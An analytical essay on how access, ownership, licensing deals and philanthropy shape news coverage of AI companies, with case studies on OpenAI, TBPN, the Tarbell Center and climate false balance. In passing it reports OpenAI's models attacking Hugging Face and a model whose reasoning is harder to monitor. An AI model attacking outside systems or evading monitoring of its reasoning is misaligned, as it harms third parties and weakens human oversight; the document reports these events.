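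Coverage of catastrophe has probably changed even more. Carma's newest sample, in *Perceptions of AI* (2026), contains 6,006 articles from January to June 2026, and Carma describes a shift from AI as a "productivity tool" to AI as "strategic infrastructure". The sample ends a month before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and well before Coxon's resignation. A count for September 2026 would very likely put existential risk above 7%, but it would be more useful to count how many of those articles contained any evidence the reporter had obtained from outside the AI companies.

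## Access journalism

Access journalism is reporting in which fear of losing cooperation changes what the reporter publishes. To get evidence that an AI company hasn't chosen to publish, a reporter usually needs help from current or former employees. Most good business reporting relies on such people, so interviewing a chief executive or spending a day in a laboratory doesn't make a story access journalism. But a reporter who leaves out a company's broken promise because the company might stop inviting her to briefings is practising access journalism. The article would be identical if she had left the promise out because her editor thought readers already knew about it, but that would be ordinary news judgement.

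Content analysis alone can't detect access journalism, and reporters have little reason to admit to it. The best evidence comes from business news, where economists can at least compare reporters who are close to a company with reporters who aren't.

### Private information for kind words

In 2003 the economists Alexander Dyck and Luigi Zingales described a bargain, which can be unspoken, between companies and financial reporters. A company has private information that a reporter needs, and the reporter can make the company look good or bad. As *News Bias in Financial Journalists' Social Networks* (Xu, 2024) summarises the argument, the reporter may come to feel that she owes the company favourable coverage in return for access.

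Reporters might soften their coverage of a company to keep their access to it, or they might use that access to write better stories, since investors pay for accurate news. Xu tested both ideas on 651 corporate takeover bids between 1997 and 2016 that the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times had both covered. Because the articles being compared were about the same bid, the quality of the deal can't explain a difference in tone. Xu counted a reporter as having a working relationship with the bidding company if she had covered it at least twice in the previous year. Articles by these reporters contained 36.7% fewer negative words, which would cut the number in a typical 700-word article from about ten to about six.

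Fear of losing access is only one possible reason. Reporters may also like the executives they talk to, or come to share their view of business. Articles contained about 20% fewer negative words when the reporter and the chief executive had attended the same university, a tie the company cannot take away. Such ties were rare, so Xu draws no strong conclusion from them, but the result suggests that a good part of the 36.7% comes from something other than fear.

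Xu also looked at cases where a connected reporter had left for a better job elsewhere shortly before the bid, so the newspaper had to use someone else. In this smaller sample of 320 articles, the estimated effect of a working relationship was about 37% to 63% of its original size, depending on what else Xu adjusted for. Greater knowledge doesn't seem to explain the connected reporters' gentler coverage. Bidders' share prices rose further when a connected reporter wrote the story, but the extra gain disappeared after about 40 trading days. Connected reporters also used fewer numbers and more vague language.

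Surveys give more direct evidence that companies punish reporters. In one that Xu cites, financial journalists said they often faced a backlash from companies after unfavourable stories. Klement's *It really is the attention economy* reports that, in the same survey, journalists' three main sources on a company were its press office, its senior executives and financial analysts, two of which the company controls. According to Talking Biz News, James Westphal and David Deephouse found that negative coverage can lead a chief executive to cut off the journalist, and that journalists friendly with an executive were more reluctant to report very bad results.

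### When a critical story is worth the risk

Suppose a reporter has a critical story about an AI company. Running it is worth 8 points to her newspaper, counting readers, reputation and public service. Access to the company is worth 5 points a year, starting next year, and she discounts future value by a factor of 0.8 per year. In today's terms, access is worth 4 points next year, 3.2 the year after, 2.56 the year after that, and so on, for a total of 5 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 20 points.

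If there is a 50% chance that the company will permanently end her access, publishing has an expected loss of 10. That is more than 8, so she drops the story. But if former employees and public documents could replace half of what the company gives her, the expected loss would fall to 5, and she would publish it.

She could also soften the story. Suppose a milder version is worth only 5 points but carries only a 10% chance of a ban. With no other sources, the expected loss from a ban is 2 points, so the milder version gains 3 overall, while the full story loses 2. If other sources can replace half of the access, the full story gains 3 and the milder one gains 4. Running the full story is then better than dropping it, but softening it is still better. Reporters therefore probably cut paragraphs more often than they drop whole stories, which fits Xu's finding about negative words.

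Staff cuts and the small number of frontier AI companies affect every number in the example, though not always in the same direction.

| Term | Effect of staff cuts | Effect of having few companies |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the story (8) | Falls, because fewer people read the paper and the reporter has less time to make the story good | Rises, because more people use each company's products |
| Yearly value of access (5) | Rises, because company material fills more of the paper | Rises, because each company supplies more of the news on the beat |
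| Discount factor (0.8) | Falls if the reporter expects to lose her job | Rises if she expects to cover the same few companies for years |
| Chance of a ban (50%) | Rises if the paper now has too few readers for the company to need it | Unclear, because a dominant company can punish freely but close rivals compete for coverage |
| Share of access she can replace | Falls, because finding former employees takes time | Falls, because few other people have the information |

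If the story's value fell by 45%, as traffic to large American newspapers did, it would be worth 4.4 points. The reporter would then drop it even if she could replace half of her access, because the expected loss would still be 5 points. A reporter who expects to lose her job soon might use a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.8, which would reduce the value of access from 20 to 5 and the expected loss from publishing to 2.5. She would run the story even with no other sources. Layoffs can therefore make a reporter bolder, unless she hopes that the company she covers will hire her.

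There is little direct evidence on how budgets affect this bargain. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Gurun and Butler, 2012) raises the possibility that local reporters with tight budgets reproduce more of companies' press releases, but much of its evidence concerns advertising. *Media Capture by Banks* (Durante, Fabiani and colleagues, 2025) found that European newspapers favoured the banks that had lent them money, especially when the newspapers were in financial distress. Newspapers depend on lenders and sources for different reasons, but this result makes it more plausible that poor newspapers also give in to their sources more easily.

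### Karen Hao and OpenAI

No study comparable to Xu's seems to exist for AI. The evidence that access affects AI coverage is testimony from reporters and people who have worked at AI companies. Such testimony can establish that something happened, but not how often. A researcher could apply Xu's method to model releases by comparing articles about the same launch. The Washington Post's layoffs would help such a study, because they removed experienced technology reporters for reasons unrelated to any particular launch.

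The best-known testimony comes from the journalist Karen Hao. In 2019 OpenAI let her spend three days inside the company to profile it for MIT Technology Review. She told The Nerve that she got the assignment early in her career because OpenAI then seemed serious enough for a profile but not for the magazine's senior AI reporter. Her article, published in 2020, reported that OpenAI spoke of transparency and collaboration, but that she had found it highly secretive and competitive.

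Democracy Now! later asked Hao about "a kind of total ban", and she agreed with the description. She said OpenAI was deeply unhappy with the profile and "refused to talk to me for three years", according to The Singju Post's transcript of the interview.

Hao's account supports the claim that AI companies withdraw cooperation after critical stories. It isn't an example of access journalism, because she published the criticism. It also gives only her side, and a company may refuse interviews because it believes a reporter was unfair. But whatever OpenAI's motive was, other reporters could conclude that criticism would lose them access. Reporters who avoided criticism for that reason would not be banned, so counting banned reporters would understate the problem.

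A shorter ban also deters less. If the company in the invented example cut the reporter off for three years instead of permanently, she would lose 5 × (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512), or about 9.8 points. With a 50% chance of a ban, her expected loss would be 4.9 points, and she would publish. OpenAI's ban did not cut Hao off from its workers. Amy Goodman, who interviewed her, remarked on how many of them had spoken to Hao.

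Cooperation can bring publicity as well as information. Just before Hao's book *Empire of AI* came out, Sam Altman wrote that some books about him were coming out and that people should read the two he had taken part in. Hao told Big Think that there were only three, so Altman was in effect telling people not to read hers. The penalty is mild, and most people would prefer a book about them to include their side, but an author deciding whether to offend a company would still have to consider it.

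### Embargoes and exclusive interviews

An embargo can improve a story by giving reporters time to read before they write. But a close-hold embargo, like the one in the invented model release, bars them from showing the material to outside experts. The first stories therefore contain no informed outside opinion, and they are often the most widely read.

An exclusive interview gives one outlet something its competitors don't have, so the outlet has more to lose if the company withdraws access. The company may set a time limit, rule out some subjects or ask to approve quotations, and it can choose the interviewer. An interviewer who sincerely admires the company may ask gentle questions without any fear of losing access. That doesn't meet the test for access journalism, but the audience hears much the same interview. A company that owns an outlet, as OpenAI does since buying a talk show, can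 more easily refuse difficult interviewers.

Some newsrooms seem to value access for its own sake. Jesse Eisinger, a senior reporter at the investigative outlet ProPublica, once sent a colleague to judge the features category of a leading American prize for business journalism. Talking Biz News' *Eisinger* recounts that she came back confused because the entries seemed to be mainly about what an executive did at the office or at home. This was one judge's impression of one year's entries, but newsrooms had submitted those stories as their best work.

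Companies and newsrooms usually keep the terms of briefings and interviews private, so outsiders can't know how many AI briefings forbid outside comment. A newspaper could partly fix this by adding one sentence saying that the company barred reporters from consulting experts, so readers would know why the story quotes none.

### Leaks, documents and former staff

In the invented example, whether the critical story runs depends on the reporter's other sources. In coverage of AI companies, these are mostly leaked documents and current or former employees.

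On 1 September 2026 The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and the security concerns it had raised, including that people would find it harder to monitor the model's reasoning. Eight days later, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) sent OpenAI a list of questions and asked in one of them whether "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" in Astra would affect oversight of the company's agents. The timing suggests that the article helped prompt the question, but the senator also cited OpenAI's own admission that Astra would be harder to monitor, so he had at least one other source.

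Leaks can also do harm. Three researchers whom OpenAI later fired deny having supplied the story. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the leak undermined their work towards an agreement between companies to limit models that people can't monitor. They had an obvious reason to distance themselves from the leak, but their argument is credible, since companies are less likely to negotiate frankly if they expect the talks to be reported.

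Reporters also can't get leaked documents about events that a company never recorded. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 over allegations of dishonesty, and he soon returned. In a 2026 interview, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, Farrow praised earlier work by Hao and Keach Hagey but said that nobody had yet given a definitive account of the evidence behind the allegations. Some people inside OpenAI told him they felt the company had covered things up or deliberately not documented them.

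Former employees can fill some of these gaps, even for very small outlets. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, published in the independent newsletter Obsolete, broke the news of a senior departure. It quoted an unnamed former senior employee, who said that an earlier head of safety work had at one point been the only person in such a role with any power. Because the source is unnamed, readers can't tell whether the person had a grudge. People who leave a company unhappy are probably more willing to talk, and what former employees know goes out of date.

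A reporter can also become dependent on a leaker. If she omits an embarrassing fact about her best source to keep the documents coming, she is practising access journalism as much as a reporter who protects the company. Coverage may understate the risks if it relies on company executives and overstate them if it relies on alarmed former employees.

Former staff of AI companies may have to give up money to speak freely. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what its researchers could publish about risk. In June 2024, current and former employees of frontier AI companies asked for a "right to warn" about the technology in an open letter,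 which VentureBeat printed in full.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings on 1 October. The same day, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

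The researchers replied with a public letter on 8 October. OpenAI answered the next day that it had fired them for a "breach of trust" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the Associated Press reported.

Each researcher gave a different account of what had gone wrong. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

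Wang said OpenAI's reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, she had asked IT to remove it, and she reported the problem within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. He said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and he believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

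OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including clear violations of its rules on handling information. It gave no specifics and didn't link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the findings of OpenAI's investigation. A company needs to punish people who misuse customers' data or reveal security weaknesses, but it could also use a confidentiality rule to remove people it finds inconvenient. Its public statements would look much the same in either case.

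None of the three says they were a source for the press, and they deny leaking to The Information or telling the media about their own dismissal. METR is an evaluator, not a news organisation, so it would be wrong to describe the case as OpenAI firing people for talking to journalists.

The dismissals could still affect journalism by making other employees more cautious. If a researcher can't tell which conversations with approved outsiders could get her fired, she will probably avoid unapproved ones with reporters. She would take all the risk of speaking, while most of the benefit would go to strangers. Korbak and colleagues write that their former coworkers are already afraid to speak. They are in a good position to know, but they are also parties to the dispute, and nobody has measured the effect. They ask OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. Clear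 rules would also help reporters tell retaliation from ordinary enforcement.

Some employees speak publicly despite the fear. Before the dismissals, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a public petition about pacing AI development, according to the letter. But a petition only shows what its signers think. To check a safety report, a reporter needs someone to disclose facts, usually alone and often against company rules.

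### What access makes possible

Hao's profile of OpenAI is also the best argument for access. She spent three days watching the company, which let her compare its stated values with its behaviour. She could also use that access without becoming dependent on the company, provided she didn't need to go back.

Long experience with companies also seems to help. In *The Hidden Face of the Media*, Li (2015) examined 296,497 Wall Street Journal articles and found that those by experienced and reputable reporters were more informative about companies' future earnings. This doesn't contradict Xu, who adjusted for experience and industry expertise. A reporter may get better by covering an industry for years and still be too gentle with the companies she covers most.

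Even people with formal power over a company can need the press. In Chicago Booth's *Why a Strong Economy Needs a Strong Press*, a former director of two large companies explains that board members get little information, and that management has usually "precooked" it. A newspaper story gives them something specific to ask about. OpenAI's directors may be in a similar position, since much of what they know about its models has to come from the staff they oversee.

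Some of the most damaging stories about private companies have come from publications that needed cooperation from the companies' industries. Fortune (2023) points out that CoinDesk, which covers cryptocurrency, uncovered the trouble at the crypto exchange FTX, and that the Wall Street Journal exposed the fraud at the blood-testing company Theranos. The invented example, in which access was worth 20 points, helps explain why. A story worth more than 20 would run even if the company were certain to ban the reporter for good. Fear of losing access is therefore unlikely to hide a scandal on the scale of Theranos once a reporter has the evidence. It is more likely to keep smaller stories from readers, such as a safety test that a company described too generously or a promise it quietly dropped.

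## Owners, licensing deals and grants

An AI company can refuse to speak to a newsroom's reporters as punishment. It can also own the newsroom, pay to use its articles, fight it in court or give it money. Groups that worry about AI give newsrooms money too. Each of these ties creates a conflict of interest, where someone whose job calls for impartial judgement stands to gain by judging one way. The conflict exists even if no one gives in to it, so to prove influence, a critic has to show that the coverage would have been different without the tie.

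The Washington Post's layoff of the reporter who covered Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, is weak evidence of influence by Jeff Bezos, who founded Amazon and owns the Post. His conflict of interest is obvious, and the layoff could have looked like a favour to him. But the cuts took about three-quarters of the technology team, so she would probably have lost her job whatever she covered. Even if the Post had been certain to remove its Amazon reporter, her layoff would have been only about a third more likely than under cuts that ignored what reporters covered.

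| Tie | Example | Most likely effect on coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | OpenAI and the talk show TBPN | Kinder to the owner and harder on its rivals |
| Payment for content | Amazon and the New York Times | Gentler with the company that pays |
| Litigation | The New York Times and OpenAI | Harsher on the company in court, especially about copying |
| Philanthropy | The Tarbell Center and NPR | More stories on subjects the donor cares about |

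Any of these effects could go in the opposite direction. An editor who fears looking bought may be tougher on a company that pays her newspaper, and a publisher's lawyers may ask reporters to be careful about a company the publisher is suing.

### OpenAI buys a talk show

On 2 April 2026, OpenAI announced that it had bought TBPN, a live show about technology and business that runs for three hours every weekday. Its hosts, John Coogan and Jordi Hays, had interviewed Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

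In *OpenAI acquires TBPN*, Simo (2026), OpenAI's head of applications, told staff that the agreement protected the show's right to choose its guests and make its own editorial decisions. Simo also said that TBPN would sit in OpenAI's strategy organisation and report to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, and looked forward to using the team's talent for communications and marketing outside the show. The people who question AI executives on air may therefore also be helping OpenAI with its publicity.

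Coogan told viewers that the hosts could say whatever they wanted because they were live and didn't need anyone's approval. Altman said he didn't expect them to go any easier on OpenAI. A live broadcast makes it hard for a company to approve questions in advance, but hosts can still choose to leave some questions out.

TBPN's loss of its own income is more worrying than its reporting line. According to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, the show was profitable, had no outside investors and hoped to triple its advertising revenue to $15 million in 2026. The advertising business will wind down under OpenAI, and TBPN's independence now depends on an agreement whose terms are private. OpenAI presumably wanted the audience, since the lost revenue hardly matters to a company that had just raised money at a valuation of $852 billion.

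Axios also doubted that executives from rival companies would keep appearing on the show, and suggested that it could become ordinary corporate content with OpenAI's partners and investors as guests. That could happen even if OpenAI kept every promise, because rivals can choose not to appear.

TBPN already had ties to Altman before the sale. He had invested in Coogan's first company, and the two had known each other for about 13 years. A researcher could compare the show's guests and questions before and after April, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison. If the show was equally gentle in both periods, that would suggest the purchase changed little, but it wouldn't mean the show had ever been independent-minded.

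### Suing one AI company and selling to another

AI companies use news articles to train their models and to answer users' questions. Publishers can sue them for copyright infringement or sell them a licence, and many do both. The Tow Center keeps a public tracker of these deals, suits and grants, which it launched alongside Columbia Journalism Review's *Lawsuit or License?* (2025). By then nearly twenty media groups had licensed their work to OpenAI. The New York Times was suing OpenAI while licensing its work to Amazon for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year. Most publishers could not afford to sue or to negotiate a formal deal.

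The tracker's update in Columbia Journalism Review's *Who wins, who sues, who pays the price* covers October 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation gave $50 million to 163 American nonprofits, 29 of them journalism organisations. A week later USA Today Co. sued OpenAI for more than $250 million. Canadian publishers sued Anthropic, which had until then stayed out of deals and disputes with the news industry. Google expanded a pilot programme that pays for content, signing more than 400 publications worldwide.

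Licensing payments vary widely. Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*, reports that Meta will pay News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, up to $50 million a year, while OpenAI's deal with the Indian Express Group could be worth $3 million. More than 30 American local publishers with a combined 400 titles are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. Lawsuits can also end in deals, as when the Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo settled with OpenAI by signing an agreement. A publisher that is suing an AI company may therefore hope to become its paid partner, so its interest in attacking the company may not last.

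These disputes are mainly about copying, not catastrophic risk. A publisher seeking damages gains if people believe that chatbots take readers away from newspapers, but it gains little from a story about bioweapons. A publisher with a licence needs the AI company to stay in business and renew. If lawsuits bias coverage at all, they should therefore mostly affect stories about a present harm, whereas licences could soften stories about any kind of risk. This is reasoning from incentives, and nobody has measured either effect.

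### OpenAI's grants to local news

OpenAI also gives newsrooms money and software without buying their articles. In July 2026 it renewed its support for the American Journalism Project, which funds nonprofit local news, with $5 million in cash and $3 million in credits for its technology over two years. The first agreement, in 2023, provided $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits. Credits for OpenAI's products therefore make up $8 million of the $18 million total. They probably cost the company less than their face value, and they get newsrooms used to its tools.

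Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* quotes OpenAI executive Tom Rubin as saying that such partnerships show AI can benefit society. The money mostly helps newsrooms use AI for work such as translation, data analysis and fundraising, and doesn't pay them to investigate AI companies. The article ends by disclosing that OpenAI licenses part of Axios' archive and helped pay for its expansion into several cities, so Axios also has a conflict of interest.

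In September OpenAI put another $10 million, half of it in credits, into a fellowship programme at the Lenfest Institute, which supports local journalism. Microsoft shared the cost of the first round, but OpenAI is funding this one alone, according to *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

This money clearly hasn't stopped recipients from opposing OpenAI and Microsoft in court. TheWrap's *OpenAI and Microsoft Put $10 Million Into Local News Fellowship* lists The Seattle Times and Newsday among the first five recipients. Both sued the two companies in September (The Seattle Times and Newsday, *Complaint*, 2026). ProPublica, an investigative newsroom that also took part in the Lenfest programme, later co-signed a legal brief in the publishers' cases, according to Editor and Publisher's *News/Media Alliance files amicus brief in news publisher suits*.

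In *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding*, Werdmuller (2026), ProPublica's former technology director, says he never felt he had to give up the newsroom's very careful approach to AI. He is credible because he has left ProPublica and describes himself as far from an AI fan, but he ran technology there and can't speak for its reporters. The lawsuits are also limited evidence, because publishers and their lawyers decide whether to sue. Their willingness to sue doesn't show that an editor at a small nonprofit would run a harsh story about the company that paid for her software.

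### The Tarbell Center and NBC News

Money also comes from the other side of the AI debate. According to its *Fellowship* page, the Tarbell Center trains journalists for three months and then places them in newsrooms for nine, with salaries of $75,000 to $120,000 for most fellows. Time, Bloomberg, The Verge and the Los Angeles Times have taken fellows. Many of the center's donors belong to or sympathise with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and includes many people who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe.

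In October 2025 the fellow at NBC News wrote the story that started the dispute, *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). It reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas in the company's legal battle with Elon Musk. The nonprofits called the demands overly broad and saw them as intimidation. One of the groups in the story was the Future of Life Institute, which warns about AI risk and is also a Tarbell donor. OpenAI privately pointed out the donor connection to NBC, which added a disclosure to the article without announcing it. By Tani's account, OpenAI was frustrated by who had paid for the reporting, not by the reporting itself. The company declined to comment to him.

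OpenAI was right that readers should have known about the donation, but it was small. A grants database, Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, records about $26 million given to Tarbell from 2022 to 2026. The institute gave $150,000 of that, or 0.6%, though its share may have been larger in October 2025 because the total includes later grants. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the institute, gave another $2.1 million, bringing their combined share to about 9%.

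Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provided 89% of the money. It manages the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and Tani describes it as a foundation with ties to Anthropic. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic. A reader judging a critical story about OpenAI might care more about these donors' links to Anthropic, its main rival, than about the smaller donation that NBC disclosed.

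None of this shows that a donor steered the story. Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, said that the center never directs "coverage, assignments, or angles", and that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. Coefficient Giving's communications director, Naina Bajekal, said the foundation had no involvement in coverage decisions. Bajekal isn't a neutral judge of the arrangement, since she used to be executive editor of Time, which has had four fellows. People familiar with the placements at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company said, off the record, that the fellows answer to editors there. An executive at another host newsroom accused OpenAI of looking for a conspiracy "instead of inward".

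OpenAI's allies argue that newsrooms are accepting free labour and tilting their coverage towards one ideology. The conservative Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics in the 2025 fellows' work, but it gave no count and didn't compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets. Its examples include deepfakes, cheating and data centres' energy use, which reporters without outside funding also cover. Some of the fellows' stories were positive about AI, and Tani mentions scoops critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

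The Examiner makes a stronger point about NBC's budget. NBC announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after its Tarbell fellow arrived on a salary paid by someone else. If a newsroom cuts the reporters it pays for and keeps the ones it gets free, donors affect which subjects it covers even if they never speak to an editor. The NBC story could be completely accurate and still exist only because of the grant. Donors can fill a real gap, because the market pays so poorly for accountability reporting. But they will naturally fund the subjects they care about, and nobody was offering NBC a free reporter to cover nursing homes, for example.

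The fellows may also be better prepared than other journalists. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, wrote on Manifund that Tarbell journalists who contacted him had read the relevant paper, asked critical questions and made fewer factual errors than most. He added that he wasn't judging them by whether they agreed with him. But he wrote this while recommending a $10,000 donation to the center, so he is both a source for its journalists and a backer of their programme.

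Tani thought the fellows had produced interesting work, but that editors should think twice before welcoming journalists paid by an organisation with a point of view. His outlet, Semafor, had taken a fellow but ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. He also asked a specialist in nonprofit media ethics for an opinion, but the specialist declined because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

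### From single reporters to whole desks

Tarbell has grown quickly since the dispute. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that Crosson announced a fund for newsrooms and large reporting projects, to be spent by the end of 2027. Earlier grants ranged from $1,000 to $20,000 and totalled about $400,000 over four years. New grants will usually be between $50,000 and $500,000. NPR's podcast *Machine Gods* received $480,000, and NPR's Power and Influence team $250,000.

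*Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists the fund's priorities, which include frontier AI companies, lobbying, incidents and AI's effects on jobs. They also include AI's potential benefits, so the fund isn't limited to coverage of catastrophe. Recipients keep control of their editorial decisions. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Kevin Roose, who hosts *Machine Gods* with Casey Newton, said Tarbell hadn't interfered when Newton worked with it before.

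If a nine-month fellow leaves, the newsroom loses one reporter, but a team that relies on a $500,000 grant may have to close when the grant ends, which gives its editor a reason to consider what the donor would like to read. Tarbell also publishes its own newsletter, *Transformer*. Its fundraising page on Manifund listed two goals: to grow from 6,000 to 40,000 subscribers and to become the definitive source on transformative AI for decision-makers in government and industry. The defence that host editors control the work doesn't apply to *Transformer*, because Tarbell is the publisher.

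Other donors fund coverage of different risks. The Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* announced up to $25,000 each for nine journalists investigating surveillance, government algorithms and AI's physical infrastructure. It accused large technology companies of "capturing media through grantmaking" and of pushing stories about extinction. The fellows must also plan how to get their findings to communities and policymakers, which gives the funder a say in what happens after publication. Philanthropy as a whole therefore doesn't push AI coverage in one direction, but a newsroom's only donor may push that newsroom's coverage in one.

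### Does money change coverage?

The best test comes from car advertising. In *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (2021), the economists Graham Beattie, Ruben Durante, Brian Knight and Ananya Sen studied how American newspapers covered car safety recalls. Every newspaper has the same news to report, as with the takeover bids in Xu's study, so the recall itself can't explain why a paper with many Ford advertisements would cover a Ford recall less than other papers.

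The researchers found that newspapers with more Ford advertising covered Ford recalls less. Local readers' interests should have had the opposite effect, because Ford probably advertises most where many people drive Fords, and those people want to know if their brakes are faulty. The drop in coverage was larger for more severe recalls, which readers most need to hear about. Competition from other newspapers reduced the bias, while competition from online platforms for advertising increased it. The study also found suggestive evidence that lower coverage led to more deaths on the road.

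The effect of online competition suggests that newspapers give in more easily when they are short of money, as the study of European newspapers and their banks also found. So it is plausible that a struggling publisher would go easy on an AI company that pays it. But an AI company with a multi-year licence pays on a schedule, so it can't withdraw its money as quickly as a car maker can move its advertising. Its leverage should be weakest just after signing and strongest near renewal, so a study of only the first year of a deal could miss any effect on coverage.

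No published study appears to have tested whether AI licensing deals change coverage. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Political Economy of AI and News*, a project that ran until October 2024, examined what AI companies want from publishers and how they use their power over them, but not whether the deals affect coverage. Any claim that these deals soften coverage, or by how much, is therefore an inference from evidence from advertising and banking.

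A researcher could now run a similar test using OpenAI's published incidents. These resemble recalls because every newsroom could read about them at the same time, and the Tow Center's tracker shows which publishers had a deal. Anthropic would make a good comparison because it had almost no financial dealings with publishers before October 2026. If newspapers that OpenAI pays covered 45% of its incidents and newspapers without a deal covered 55%, while both groups covered 60% of Anthropic's, the 10-point gap would need an explanation specific to OpenAI and the newspapers it pays. The comparison would still be imperfect, because publishers that sign deals may have been friendlier to OpenAI from the start. The same method would work for Tarbell, by comparing its fellows' stories with those of other AI reporters in the same newsrooms.

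### Disclosure, firewalls and pooled money

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. NYU Ethics and Journalism's *Ethically Navigating Editorial Relationships with Newsroom Donors* recommends a note at the bottom of every article saying that the outlet takes donations, with a summary of its independence policy or a link to it. Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks its partner newsrooms to disclose its support. The timing of disclosure also matters. NBC added its note after OpenAI complained, so earlier readers didn't see it.

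Disclosures can also get lost. The Texas Tribune, a nonprofit news site, found that other outlets republished its stories without them. Even a complete disclosure may not help readers much. The Seattle Times has taken a grant from a programme that OpenAI funds, is suing OpenAI and is a partner newsroom of Tarbell. A reader who learned all this at the end of an article about OpenAI would know to be careful, but not which way the article might be biased.

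A firewall separates the people who raise money from the people who decide what to publish. Retraction Watch's *Our Editorial Independence Policy* reproduces the Institute for Nonprofit News's requirement for a firewall between coverage decisions and "sources of all revenue". Tarbell says it has two, one between its donors and its own work and another between itself and the newsrooms it funds. Firewalls are good at stopping instructions, but they can't stop an editor from guessing what a funder would like, and article-level disclosure makes guessing easier by identifying the funder.

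The institute's communications director, Sharene Azmi, told Columbia Journalism Review that worries about donors are overblown. "People said the same thing about advertisers," she said. But the recall study suggests that the worries about advertisers were justified.

Pooled funding combines money from many donors so that no single donor can threaten the budget by leaving. Tarbell has 11 funders, but 89% of its recorded funding comes from Coefficient Giving, and the latest Lenfest round has only one funder, OpenAI. NYU warns that large sole donors are especially likely to cause problems. A pool also needs donors who disagree with each other, because ten donors with the same fears would favour much the same stories as one. Journalism funders could build a broader pool, but donors may give less if they can't choose the subject.

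Funders can also examine their own conflicts. The Poynter Institute, which trains journalists, released model policies for them in November 2026. Editor and Publisher's *Poynter releases new conflict of interest guidelines for journalism funders* explains that a foundation's donors, staff and board members often have close ties to organisations covered by the newsrooms it funds. With such a policy, Tarbell could have learned about the NBC story before hearing of it from OpenAI, but only if someone outside the newsroom had known the story was coming. The firewall is meant to keep outsiders from knowing that, so the host newsroom has to check for conflicts itself, using a list of the funder's donors.

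## Climate change and false balance

False balance means giving opposing claims equal standing when the evidence or expert opinion behind them is very unequal. A reporter can mislead readers about a risk this way by quoting two people who disagree and treating them as equals, even without pressure from a company, owner or donor. Climate change coverage is the best-known example.

Balance also saves reporters time. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, cite earlier researchers who called it "a surrogate for validity checks", because a typical journalist has neither the time nor the expertise to find out which claim is right. Two phone calls take half an hour, while reading the research could take a week. Even so, false balance in coverage of what causes climate change declined as newsrooms shrank, when one would expect it to have spread.

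The argument that false balance does harm has four steps: experts overwhelmingly agree, news coverage presents them as evenly split, readers come to believe they are split, and people who believe this are less willing to support action. The evidence is strong for the first step and weakest for the last.

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) puts agreement in the peer-reviewed literature that human activity is changing the climate at 97% to 99.9%. Agreement wasn't always this strong. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, said in its first report that scientists were unlikely to detect the human effect unequivocally for at least another decade. By 1996 the panel had found a "discernible" human influence.

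### What newspapers printed about the causes

Boykoff and Boykoff sampled 636 news stories that mentioned global warming, published from 1988 to 2002 in the Wall Street Journal, the Los Angeles Times, the New York Times and the Washington Post. Of these, 340 dealt with whether people were causing the warming. About 53% of the 340 gave roughly equal attention to human causes and natural fluctuations. Another 35% presented both views but stressed the human contribution, which the researchers considered closest to the science. About 6% stressed doubt, and another 6% presented only the human contribution.

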